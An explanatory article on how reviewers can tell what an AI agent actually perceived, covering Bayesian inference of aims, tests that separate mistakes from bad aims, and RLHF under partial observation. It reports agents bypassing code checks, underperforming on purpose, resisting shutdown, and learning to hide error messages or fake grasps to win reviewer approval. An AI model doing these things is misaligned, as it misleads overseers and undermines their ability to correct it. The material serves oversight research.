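# Showing Human Reviewers What an AI Agent Perceived

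## What the agent received and what the reviewer sees

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information and acts on it, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot that clears a table, or software that operates a web browser. A reviewer is a person who judges the agent's behavior, either during the run or from a recording afterwards. Reviewers usually work from a video, a log or a summary, which often differs from what the agent received. A reviewer who overlooks this difference can misjudge what the agent was trying to do, whether it made a mistake, and whether it acted unsafely.

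*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot tidying the middle of a table while a person watches a video at the right-hand end. The person gets thirsty and asks, "Can you pass the cup?" The cup is at the left end, and it has never entered the robot's camera view because the robot has been busy and has not turned its head. Robot cameras typically cover less than 60 degrees horizontally, while people see more than 180. According to Wang and colleagues, onlookers in an earlier study of this scenario assumed that the robot could see the cup, expected it to hand the cup over, and demanded an explanation they would not have needed if they had understood what it could see.

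The earlier study describes the failure a little differently. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) showed 372 people videos of a robot failing to hand over a cup. They write that the cup was slightly out of reach, which they did not tell participants. *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, by Han, Yanco and Phillips, likewise calls the cup "almost-reachable". In four of the six versions the robot looked at the cup, which is hard to reconcile with the cup being outside its view. The point about vision is therefore probably a later interpretation.

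Either way, the onlookers lacked a fact that would have explained the robot's behavior, and they supplied their own explanations. They wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head to say it could not reach the cup, they took this as disobedience. Forty-three of them wanted an explanation so that they could help fix the robot or get it fixed, though nothing in it was broken. The 2026 paper's own experiment does directly support the assumption about vision. People with no visual aid correctly judged whether a robot could see an object only 66% of the time.

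### State, policy, trajectory

The state is how the agent's surroundings really are at a given moment, whether or not anyone can see them. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an introductory course on reinforcement learning (training by reward), defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial description that may omit things. In the 2026 version, the cup is part of the state but isn't in any of the robot's observations.

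A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it receives into an action. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, a test suite for robot models that follow written instructions, set this out in two steps. The policy π gives a probability for each action a at time t, given the observation o and the instruction l:

π(a_t | o_t, l)

The world then moves to its next state s, with a probability that depends on the current state and the action:

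P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The state appears in the second formula but not the first. The agent chooses based on its observation, but the consequences depend on the actual state. Reviewers mostly see the consequences, so they can easily judge a choice by facts that didn't influence it.

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's inputs and actions over one run. A trace is the version of that record that an interface shows to a reviewer. A trace may leave out inputs, add a camera angle the agent never had, or summarize an hour of activity in a paragraph.

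### Three meanings of "perceived"

If an agent is driving a car toward a red traffic light and a reviewer asks whether the agent saw the light, the question is ambiguous.

It could be about the received input, which is exactly what reached the agent at that step, after cropping, shrinking, truncation or other processing. If the software trims the top off every camera frame before passing it on, the red lamp is missing from the received input, even though the raw footage shows it clearly.

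It could be about the used information, the part of the received input that changed what the agent did. Suppose the red lamp is in the frame and the car stops, but it would have stopped without the lamp because of the brake lights ahead. In that case, the agent received the lamp but did not use it.

Or it could be about the represented content, which is what the agent internally took its input to mean. The lamp might appear intact in the input, but the agent might take it for green. If the car then drives on for that reason, the lamp did change its behavior, but the agent got the lamp's meaning wrong.

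Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, examine this kind of error in vision-language models, which take in images and text. In their opening example, a model calls a red light green. Either it never encoded the red, or it encoded the red but didn't use it when answering. To distinguish these cases, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of two models and tested whether it could find evidence there for the right color, material or shape. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Pushing the models' attention toward the relevant object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, which is some reason to believe the probe.

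These models are small and far behind the best of 2026, and the shares may well be different elsewhere. The reviewer's problem should carry over, though, since the answer "green" looks the same in both cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on visual tasks and attributes 53% to perception, meaning errors about things plainly present in the picture, such as scale or the direction something faces. So an intact input does very little to guarantee that a model will perceive it correctly. But the common label "perception error" also doesn't show whether a model lacked the information internally or had it and didn't use it.

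Correct behavior can also mislead reviewers about what a model perceived. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images in twelve benchmarks step by step. A substantial fraction of the answers were still marked correct at every level of blur, so for those answers the models could hardly have relied on the fine detail the questions were meant to test.

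*LIBERO-PRO* reports a physical version of this. The researchers told a robot model to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but removed the bottle from the scene. The arm still went to the usual spot and closed on air. The model also made nearly the same movements when the researchers replaced the instruction with gibberish. A memorized movement that draws on very little of the input explains both results. *LIBERO-PRO* classifies the missing-bottle case as hallucination, but the grasp alone doesn't show what the model represented.

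An agent's account of what it saw is poor evidence of what it received, so reviewers can't rely on asking it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, even license plate numbers. The same thing can happen when an upload fails, and the resulting transcript looks no different from any other.

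Represented content is the hardest of the three to define, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as representing something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the term across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the weakest sense, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it. This sense doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image has as much visual information as before but still reaches to the wrong side. To say that their visual system *mis*represents where things are, one needs some idea of what the information is for. A stronger sense requires the internal state to play a causal role in what the system does.

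If a model answered "green" while "red" was present somewhere in its internal activity, it represented red by the weak standard but may not have done so by the strong one. "What the agent took its input to mean" is closer to the strong standard, so a probe that finds "red" inside a network is evidence that the information was available, but does not by itself show that the agent took the light to be red.

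### Three mismatches between agent and reviewer

Even a reviewer who cares only about received input has to compare it with their own view. *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) separates two levels of taking someone else's visual perspective: working out whether they can see an object, and working out how things are arranged from where they stand. People can fail at the first, simpler level because they have either more or less in view than the agent.

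**The reviewer sees more.** The cup is the standard case, but the reviewer may also have seen earlier moments that are missing from the agent's current input. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, reports that most of them receive only the current time step. A reviewer who has watched the whole video remembers a cup going into a drawer, but the robot's current frame shows only a closed drawer. Some newer systems keep a memory (MemER, for example, stores selected frames and handles tasks that need several minutes of recall), so the reviewer has to know whether the system under review has one. Otherwise, they may blame the agent for ignoring something that was not in its input.

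The reviewer sees less than the agent received. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed people a video in which someone moves a ball from one basket to another while a blackout curtain hides the baskets from a robot. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the viewers looked at before it pointed to a basket. Of the 13 viewers who gave a usable glance, 11 expected the robot to point to the ball's original basket. They would be wrong if the robot's sensors worked through cloth, although the same guess would be sensible about a person.

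People can also get less information from an ordinary picture than the agent does. *FlowBench* (2026) found that on questions about which objects lie within a given distance, people answered correctly 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, 85.6% of the time. The comparison is rough because the people and the model answered different subsets of the questions. A reviewer who misses something the agent saw may think a justified action had no good reason behind it, or may blame a mistake on ignorance when the agent had the information to avoid it.

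**The reviewer sees the same thing in another form.** *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that moving a robot's camera can change the actions its model predicts even when nothing on the table has moved. Someone standing beside the robot would see the same objects in the same places and no cause for the change. Similarly, a software agent's reviewer looks at a finished web page, while the agent may have worked from the page's underlying text. The reviewer is likely to assume that whatever stands out on the finished page also stood out in the agent's version.

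One simple remedy is to tell reviewers what the agent can and cannot sense. Thellman and Ziemke tested this with a robot. Viewers who first read an on-screen note about the robot's senses predicted its behavior correctly in 24 of 38 cases, compared with 16 of 36 for viewers without the note. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few cases the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. When the blackout-curtain trial is analyzed alone, the note did help. Practice looked more promising. As viewers watched the robot respond repeatedly, their correct predictions rose from 26% on the first trial to 64% on the second, then stayed around 70%. A reviewer with a single recording of an unfamiliar agent gets no such practice, which is one argument for showing the agent's input on the screen.

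### What the reviewer has to judge

Reviewers make three judgments about an agent. The first is its intent, meaning what it was trying to bring about. The people who took a headshake for disobedience got this wrong. The second is whether it made a mistake and, if so, whether the fault lay in what it received, how it interpreted that, or what it then chose to do. The third is whether its behavior was unsafe, meaning that it did something dangerous or was about to.

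Safety depends less on perception than the other two do. A car that runs a red light endangers people whatever its camera delivered, and a reviewer should be able to tell that from the state alone. The remedy does depend on what the agent perceived. A cropped frame calls for a change to the software that prepares the images, while an agent that registered the red light and drove on needs a more drastic fix.

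The following sections cover the steps of building and testing a review display in order: deciding what the reviewer must be able to tell, capturing the agent's inputs, adding overlays or readouts, checking them, and trying the display with people.

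## Telling a mistake from a bad aim

An action depends on both an aim and a belief about the situation, so someone who sees only the action can usually explain it by several combinations of the two. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The natural explanation is that Harold wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he arrived carrying a book due the next day, he probably knew the library was closed and came to use the drop box.

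Reviewers of AI agents face the same ambiguity. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects real incidents of apparent scheming by AI systems, discusses a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or failed to recall the instructions. The study's automated classifier is instructed to assume a mundane error when in doubt. This default is sensible while bad aims are rare, but it will miss some of the incidents the study is meant to find.

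*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, classifies a harmful action as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew the action went against the user's intent and took it anyway. Applying this definition requires some idea of what the agent knew.

### How people infer aims from movement

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied such inferences with short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student leaves the office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese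 truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears on screen.

The paper's model of the viewer works backwards from the action. Let S be the situation, P what the agent perceives, B₀ and B₁ its beliefs before and after perceiving it, D its desires and A its action. With B standing for both beliefs together, Bayes' rule gives

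Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the four factors are how plausible a given mix of situation, beliefs and desires was to begin with, how likely the agent was to perceive P in that situation, how likely it was to revise its beliefs accordingly, and how likely it was then to act as it did. The viewer calculates the product for every combination and scales the results to sum to one. The model assumes that the agent usually, but not always, takes the action that seems best to it.

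Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler model, in which the student already knows where every truck is, correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. People evidently take the student's limited view into account, even when judging what the student wants.

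In a second experiment, 176 people saw the agent's path but not the food carts. They knew the agent's order of preference and had to work out which cart stood where. The model again matched their answers well, at 0.91. So people can infer what an agent must have seen from its actions when they know its aim, but reviewers usually have the harder job of working out the aim.

The correlations show that people reason roughly this way, but not that their answers are correct, since an animated student has no real desires to check them against. The viewers in the first experiment had also learned to read a marking on the screen that showed which parts of the campus the student could see at every step, in effect a small perception display. Every group had this display, so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

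In five of the original 78 scenes, the student took a longer route with nothing to gain from it, which a rational student would not do. The 2017 analysis leaves these scenes out. In the 2011 paper, which appears to report the same experiment, they account for most of the largest gaps between the model's output and the viewers' judgments. AI agents produce such scenes fairly often, as when the robot arm closed on air where a bottle used to be.

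The earlier paper also suggests why beliefs are harder to infer than desires. When a person reaches for a glass, her hand shows what she wants, but none of her movements show what she thinks is in the glass.

People apply the same habits to software. In *Can you see how I learn*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people videos of two learning agents, one cleaning up dirt without breaking furniture and one pushing an object to a target. In a questionnaire, the viewers explained what they saw in terms of the agents' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Reviewers will probably attribute aims and beliefs to an agent even if their display gives them no basis for it.

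### A deleted folder

Suppose an agent deletes a folder that held the only copy of some data. A careful agent wants to keep data that nobody can replace, and a careless one doesn't mind losing it. Before looking into the case, the reviewer puts the chance of a careless aim at 10%. The agent's input described the folder either as "duplicates" or as "only copy", and the reviewer considers these equally likely. The chances of deletion are:

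| Input | Careful agent deletes | Careless agent deletes |
|---|---|---|
| "duplicates" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "only copy" | 0.02 | 0.6 |

A reviewer who sees only the deletion has to average over the two inputs:

Careful: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46

Careless: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Chance of a careless aim: (0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.46) = 0.075 / 0.489 ≈ 15%

A reviewer who also sees the input gets one of two answers:

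"duplicates": (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%

"only copy": (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.06 / 0.078 ≈ 77%

The deletion alone hardly changes the estimate, because both kinds of agent readily delete duplicates. Given the deletion, the input very likely (92%) said "duplicates", and the 15% is a weighted average of the other two answers: 0.92 × 10% + 0.08 × 77%. So showing the input will usually lower suspicion to its starting level, and occasionally raise it sharply.

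The reviewer error to worry about comes from knowing the actual state but not the agent's input. A reviewer who later learns that the folder held the only copy may estimate 77%, but the agent's input read "duplicates", so the right estimate is 10%.

The warning-shot essay describes a test case with the same structure. The records of two copies of a model each show a payment to an email address one letter off from a friend's. One copy had instructions to divert the payment. The other paid the friend, and the researchers then edited its record so that the wrong spelling appeared everywhere, including in its input. The payments look identical, so a reviewer can tell only from the inputs that the second copy, according to its edited record, paid the address it was given.

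The reviewer also needs to know what else the agent could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), which extends the food-truck approach to people acting together, stresses that an action is informative only when compared with the alternatives the agent passed up. If the disk was full and the agent had no way to move the folder, a careful agent might delete it much more often than 2% of the time, in which case the 77% would be too high.

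### Verdicts and the evidence for them

A careless aim is one of several explanations a reviewer should be able to reach. The table lists five, with a check for each.

| Verdict | In the deletion case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false input | The input said "duplicates", or said nothing about copies | Read the recorded input. For the verdicts below, it contains "only copy" |
| Input ignored | "Only copy" stood deep in a long listing and had no effect | Move the same words to a prominent place. The agent should stop deleting |
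| Input misread | The agent took "only copy" to mean "merely a copy" | Rephrase it: "no other version exists". The agent should stop |
| Poor reasoning | The agent understood the label but assumed a backup would restore the folder | Correct the faulty step by stating that there is no backup. The agent should stop |
| Bad aim | The agent understood that the data would be lost and didn't mind | The agent keeps deleting after all these changes. Look for further signs, such as concealment |

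Each check separates its verdict from all those below it, so the first four checks cover all ten pairs of verdicts. For example, moving the label should stop an agent that overlooked it, but gives an agent that misread the label, counted on a backup or didn't care no reason to stop.

All but the first check are counterfactual tests, in which the reviewer changes one thing in the agent's surroundings and sees whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts. One rerun is rarely enough, because on the numbers above even a careless agent that understands the label leaves the folder alone 40% of the time. The chance that it would leave the folder alone in all five of five independent reruns is only about 1% (0.4⁵), compared with about 90% (0.98⁵) for a careful agent.

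The warning-shot essay lists ten cases of alarming behavior with benign explanations, and several fit the table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that instruction when the tool failed. Its input was missing instructions for that situation, and it stopped breaking the rule once they were added. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did badly on purpose in a math test after reading a document about what would happen to a model that scored too well. It often misread the document as an instruction to underperform.

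The essay's example of poor judgment is less convincing. Kimi K2 Thinking had the task of improving a prompt for solving math problems, and it often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing that. This requirement may have made it think about what it was doing, but an agent that was doing it deliberately might also stop, because the requirement suggests that somebody is checking.

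Poor reasoning and a bad aim are the hardest pair to tell apart, and *Model Incrimination* is about such cases. The researchers read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then change the environment to test them. In one investigation, Kimi had to add an automatic check to a code library, but the check blocked Kimi's work because the library already had many errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers asked what someone else should do in that position, Kimi never recommended leaving the errors, so it had probably not misread the task.

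The researchers then checked whether Kimi would try to hide its cheating by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. It did not choose a narrower review after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real, but found no substantial evidence that Kimi knew it was acting against the user's wishes. They also acknowledge that Kimi may have recognized the test or found it confusing. The case therefore falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table, as many real cases probably will.

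Investigators also have to be careful about what they conclude from a successful fix. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had resisted being shut down before it finished a task. The model stopped resisting when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority. This makes a drive for self-preservation much less likely in that setting, but an agent that exploits unclear instructions would also stop resisting once they were clarified.

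The result also doesn't carry over to other models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found large differences between them. Clearer instructions mattered there as well. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Neither confusion nor self-preservation obviously predicts this.

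Concluding that an agent made an honest mistake also requires evidence. *Why did my model do that*, another set of such investigations, included a conclusion about OpenAI's o3 whose wording one author later regretted. Confusion about what the user wanted fit all the findings, but the evidence was far from conclusive.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a more systematic approach. It varies twelve features of a test environment independently and measures how much each affects the rate of unsanctioned behavior. Six are "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent with aims such as self-preservation or gathering resources. If those six affect the rate and the others don't, that is better evidence of a bad aim than any single incident could be.

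### What the agent's input cannot settle

The 77% figure assumes that the agent took in the label. Suppose either kind of agent overlooks it 20% of the time and then acts as if the folder held duplicates. A careful agent then deletes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.196, and a careless one with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The chance of a careless aim falls to 0.066 / (0.066 + 0.176) ≈ 27%. A display that highlights "only copy" without showing whether the agent used it could therefore make a careless aim seem almost three times as likely as it is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum built a similar allowance into their model. In the version that best matched people's judgments, the student had a 10% chance of failing to notice something in plain view. A reliable readout of the agent's internal activity might help show whether it used the label.

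The example assumes that the agent's aim doesn't affect which of the two inputs it receives, but an agent that opens its own files can also choose not to look. Suppose a careful agent skips the check before deleting 5% of the time and a careless one skips it 50% of the time. Skipping the check then raises the probability of a careless aim from 10% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045) ≈ 53%, even though nothing in the agent's input suggests carelessness. Missing input excuses the agent only if it had no easy way to get the information.

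Test designers can close part of this loophole. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives models a mailbox and tools, some of them harmful. The harmful tools require identifiers that appear only in the message bodies, so a model that does harm must have received the relevant facts, though it may have copied the identifier and ignored the rest of the message. In the hardest version, every message starts out unopened, and a model that never opens any will look harmless whatever its aims are.

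Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more basic limit. They split an agent into a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior. An observer sees only the resulting policy π:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. If a planner p and a reward function R fit an agent's behavior, so do their opposites, −p and −R. An agent that skillfully destroys data therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to protect data but always picks the worst way to do it.

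Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and one of the simplest explanations is that the agent has no goals and its planner produces the observed behavior regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines inferring what humans want, but their proof also applies to humans observing machines. It assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly, so longer logs would not solve the problem. The observer needs an assumption about how rational the agent is, which observation alone can't supply.

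Reviewers make such assumptions all the time. In the deletion example, the 0.02 rests on the assumption that an agent that wants to keep data will rarely destroy it knowingly. Reviewers can reasonably dismiss a perfectly backwards agent, but one that is brilliant at coding and erratic with files is quite believable, and for that agent 0.02 could be far too low. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that we can guess an animal's drives fairly well (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) but have no comparable list for language models. Without such a list, the 10% prior is shaky too.

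Even a fully competent agent's behavior may not reveal its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that has correctly learned how two treatments affect patients' outcomes and blood pressure. It then encounters patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models fit all of the AI's observed behavior. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI's past behavior therefore can't reveal which treatment it will consider better for them.

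### Letting a machine infer the beliefs

Researchers have also tried to automate the inference. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses the Bayesian method from the food-truck work and updates its estimate of the agent's beliefs at each step from what the agent has observed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network that learns to infer beliefs, desires and destinations from paths alone.

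The simulated pedestrians move among 24 places in six categories, such as places to get food. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. For each pedestrian, the network gets ten past trips to estimate desires, five recent trips to spot changes that suggest a false belief, and the first part of the current path. When the pedestrian is halfway along the path, the network predicts the right destination 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a method that just picks the pedestrian's most frequent destination.

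It does much worse on beliefs. It is 76% accurate at inferring which places a pedestrian believes are open, but at most five of the 24 places are closed, so answering "open" every time would score at least 79%. Its F1 score for detecting false beliefs, which combines the share of false beliefs it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, is 33%. Removing the belief component changes the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

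These results also depend on assumptions that make the task easier. The pedestrians take close to the shortest route, have one goal per trip, and never change their beliefs on the way, so the network doesn't have to handle beliefs that change as they look around. During training, the simulator supplies the true beliefs and desires, which nobody has for a real agent. A Bayesian method designed around near-shortest routes identifies the destination from the complete path 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the network. Part of that gap comes from how the network averages over the path, but much of it comes from the Bayesian method's built-in knowledge of how the pedestrians plan.

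Doering and colleagues write that strongly irrational or adversarial routes would break the link between intention and behavior. An agent hiding a bad aim has good reason to take such routes. For now, recording the inputs an agent received is a better way for a reviewer to learn what it believed than inferring its beliefs from its movements.

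## What happens when reviewers judge from a partial view

In the cases so far, a reviewer's wrong verdict did not change the agent. But developers also train agents on reviewers' verdicts, and then the agent learns from the reviewers' errors. This risk is greatest when reviewers have a partial view, one that leaves out something about the state that matters to the judgment.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version. The agent starts by acting at random. Periodically, a person watches two short clips of its behavior and picks the one closer to the goal. The software looks for a scoring rule that explains the person's choices, and the agent practices to get a high score. The software then selects new clips for the person to compare, where the scoring rule is least certain. A simulated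 robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice.

### The hand in front of the object

In another of OpenAI's simulations, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to stop between the object and the camera, where it looked as if it had a grip. A picture from one camera gives few clues to depth, so a hand holding a ball looks much like a hand some distance in front of it. The simulator had the exact positions of both, but the clips didn't show them clearly. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

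The display caused the problem, and changing the display fixed it. The robot didn't need any notion of cameras or evaluators. It only had to come across a pose that people approved of, and training then reinforced that pose. This also makes a partial view more dangerous in training than in ordinary review. An evaluator who misreads depth in one clip out of a hundred will still judge a finished robot fairly well, but during training the misread pose earns approval and becomes more common, until it may be most of what the robot does.

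### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such training produces in general. Let s be a run, here meaning the full sequence of states, and let G(s) be its true value to the reviewer. The reviewer sees only O(s), such as a video or a log. From this, the reviewer forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each run s′ that might have produced that view, and rates the run at its expected value under the belief:

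G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

Given two runs, the reviewer usually prefers the one with the higher rating, and does so more reliably when the difference is bigger. If a real grasp is worth 1, a fake one is worth 0, and the reviewer thinks a clip is 80% likely to show a real grasp, then the grasp gets a rating of 0.8 whether it is real or fake.

The reviewer can overestimate a run or underestimate it:

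E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true value of its runs, J_obs(π) their average rating, and Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) the average errors. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy π_ref, normally the policy with the highest J.

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The reviewer overestimates the agent more, and the agent gets a higher rating.
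- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The reviewer underestimates the agent less, but the agent achieves less.

Neither definition requires intent. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work, which keeps the advisor well informed but leaves no time to plan the next step.

The paper's main theorem is about naive training, which treats the reviewer's choices as if the reviewer had seen everything. The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic (the same state always produces the same view) and that there are unlimited comparisons. If the trained policy gets the highest possible rating but isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the highest rating, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

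The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any run, so E⁺ minus E⁻ always equals the rating minus the true value. Averaged over a policy's runs, this gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The trained policy has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best policy, so the right-hand side grows when we move from the best policy to the trained one. The left-hand side must grow too, so either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Overestimation that rises along with the rating is called deceptive inflation, and underestimation that falls along with the true value is called overjustification.

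More comparisons wouldn't help, since the theorem already allows for an unlimited number. Changing how the reviewer answers doesn't always help either. Lang and colleagues describe a choice of three actions, two of which normally look the same to the reviewer. The better of these two occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome. Training can't credit that action for an advantage the reviewer doesn't see, so the agent learns one of the other two actions however the reviewer answers.

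Ratings would be right on average if the reviewer knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, but a reviewer with that much knowledge would have little need to review the agent.

### Two software installations

The paper's main examples involve an agent that installs software while the reviewer reads a log. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the command that discard error messages. If the installation then fails, the log looks as though the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. The reviewer dislikes hidden errors and would deduct a further r points if they knew.

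One of the paper's experiments uses r = 1 and a 50% chance of success. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 in total, and a hidden one −5. If the log shows nothing after the drivers and the reviewer thinks it 50% likely that the agent hid a failure, the rating is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Average rating |
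|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. If installing is worthwhile at all, hiding them benefits the agent as long as the reviewer's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), or about 83% here, so moderate suspicion isn't enough to deter it.

More suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect its 1 point. A reviewer who is 90% suspicious of silent logs rates stopping at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors shown is rated at its true value of −2.5, the highest rating available. The agent therefore engages in overjustification, making an attempt that will probably fail to prove that it isn't hiding a failed attempt. Whenever the chance of success is above zero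 but below one third, stopping is the best choice, but no level of suspicion makes it the top-rated one.

In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose setting also records success, but the reviewer deducts 1 point for the annoyingly long output. The table again assumes a 50% chance of success and counts only points gained or lost after Python is installed. "Trust" is the reviewer's belief that the agent installed NumPy when the log shows nothing about it.

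| After installing Python | True value | Rating at 90% trust | Rating at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent does nothing and gets credit for a quiet success when the reviewer's trust is above 30%, and produces pages of output that nobody wants when it is lower. The default installation is truly best but never gets the highest rating. At 90% trust, doing nothing literally meets the definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification, even though the agent justifies nothing, because it removes the small underestimate that comes with the default installation.

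### Correcting for the reviewer's view

If the trainer knows what the reviewer saw and what they would have believed, the trainer can allow for the partial view by looking for a scoring rule that explains the reviewer's choices as judgments of what they thought had happened, rather than of the actual runs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings with a simulated reviewer whose beliefs they specified exactly.

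| Task and chance of success | Reviewer's belief about a silent log | Naive training | Training that models the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs, errors shown | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Default installation (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose installation | Default installation (best) |

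Modeling the reviewer's view restored the best policy in three of the four settings. The paper attributes one of the three, the second row, to luck, because the feedback in the CUDA task doesn't determine what the reviewer wants. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the reviewer considers both equally likely, the reviewer's choices reveal only the average of their values. Both are actually worth 10, but the choices would fit equally well if the normal success were worth 0 and the one with error messages switched off were worth 20. An agent trained on 0 and 20 would have a strong reason to switch off error messages.

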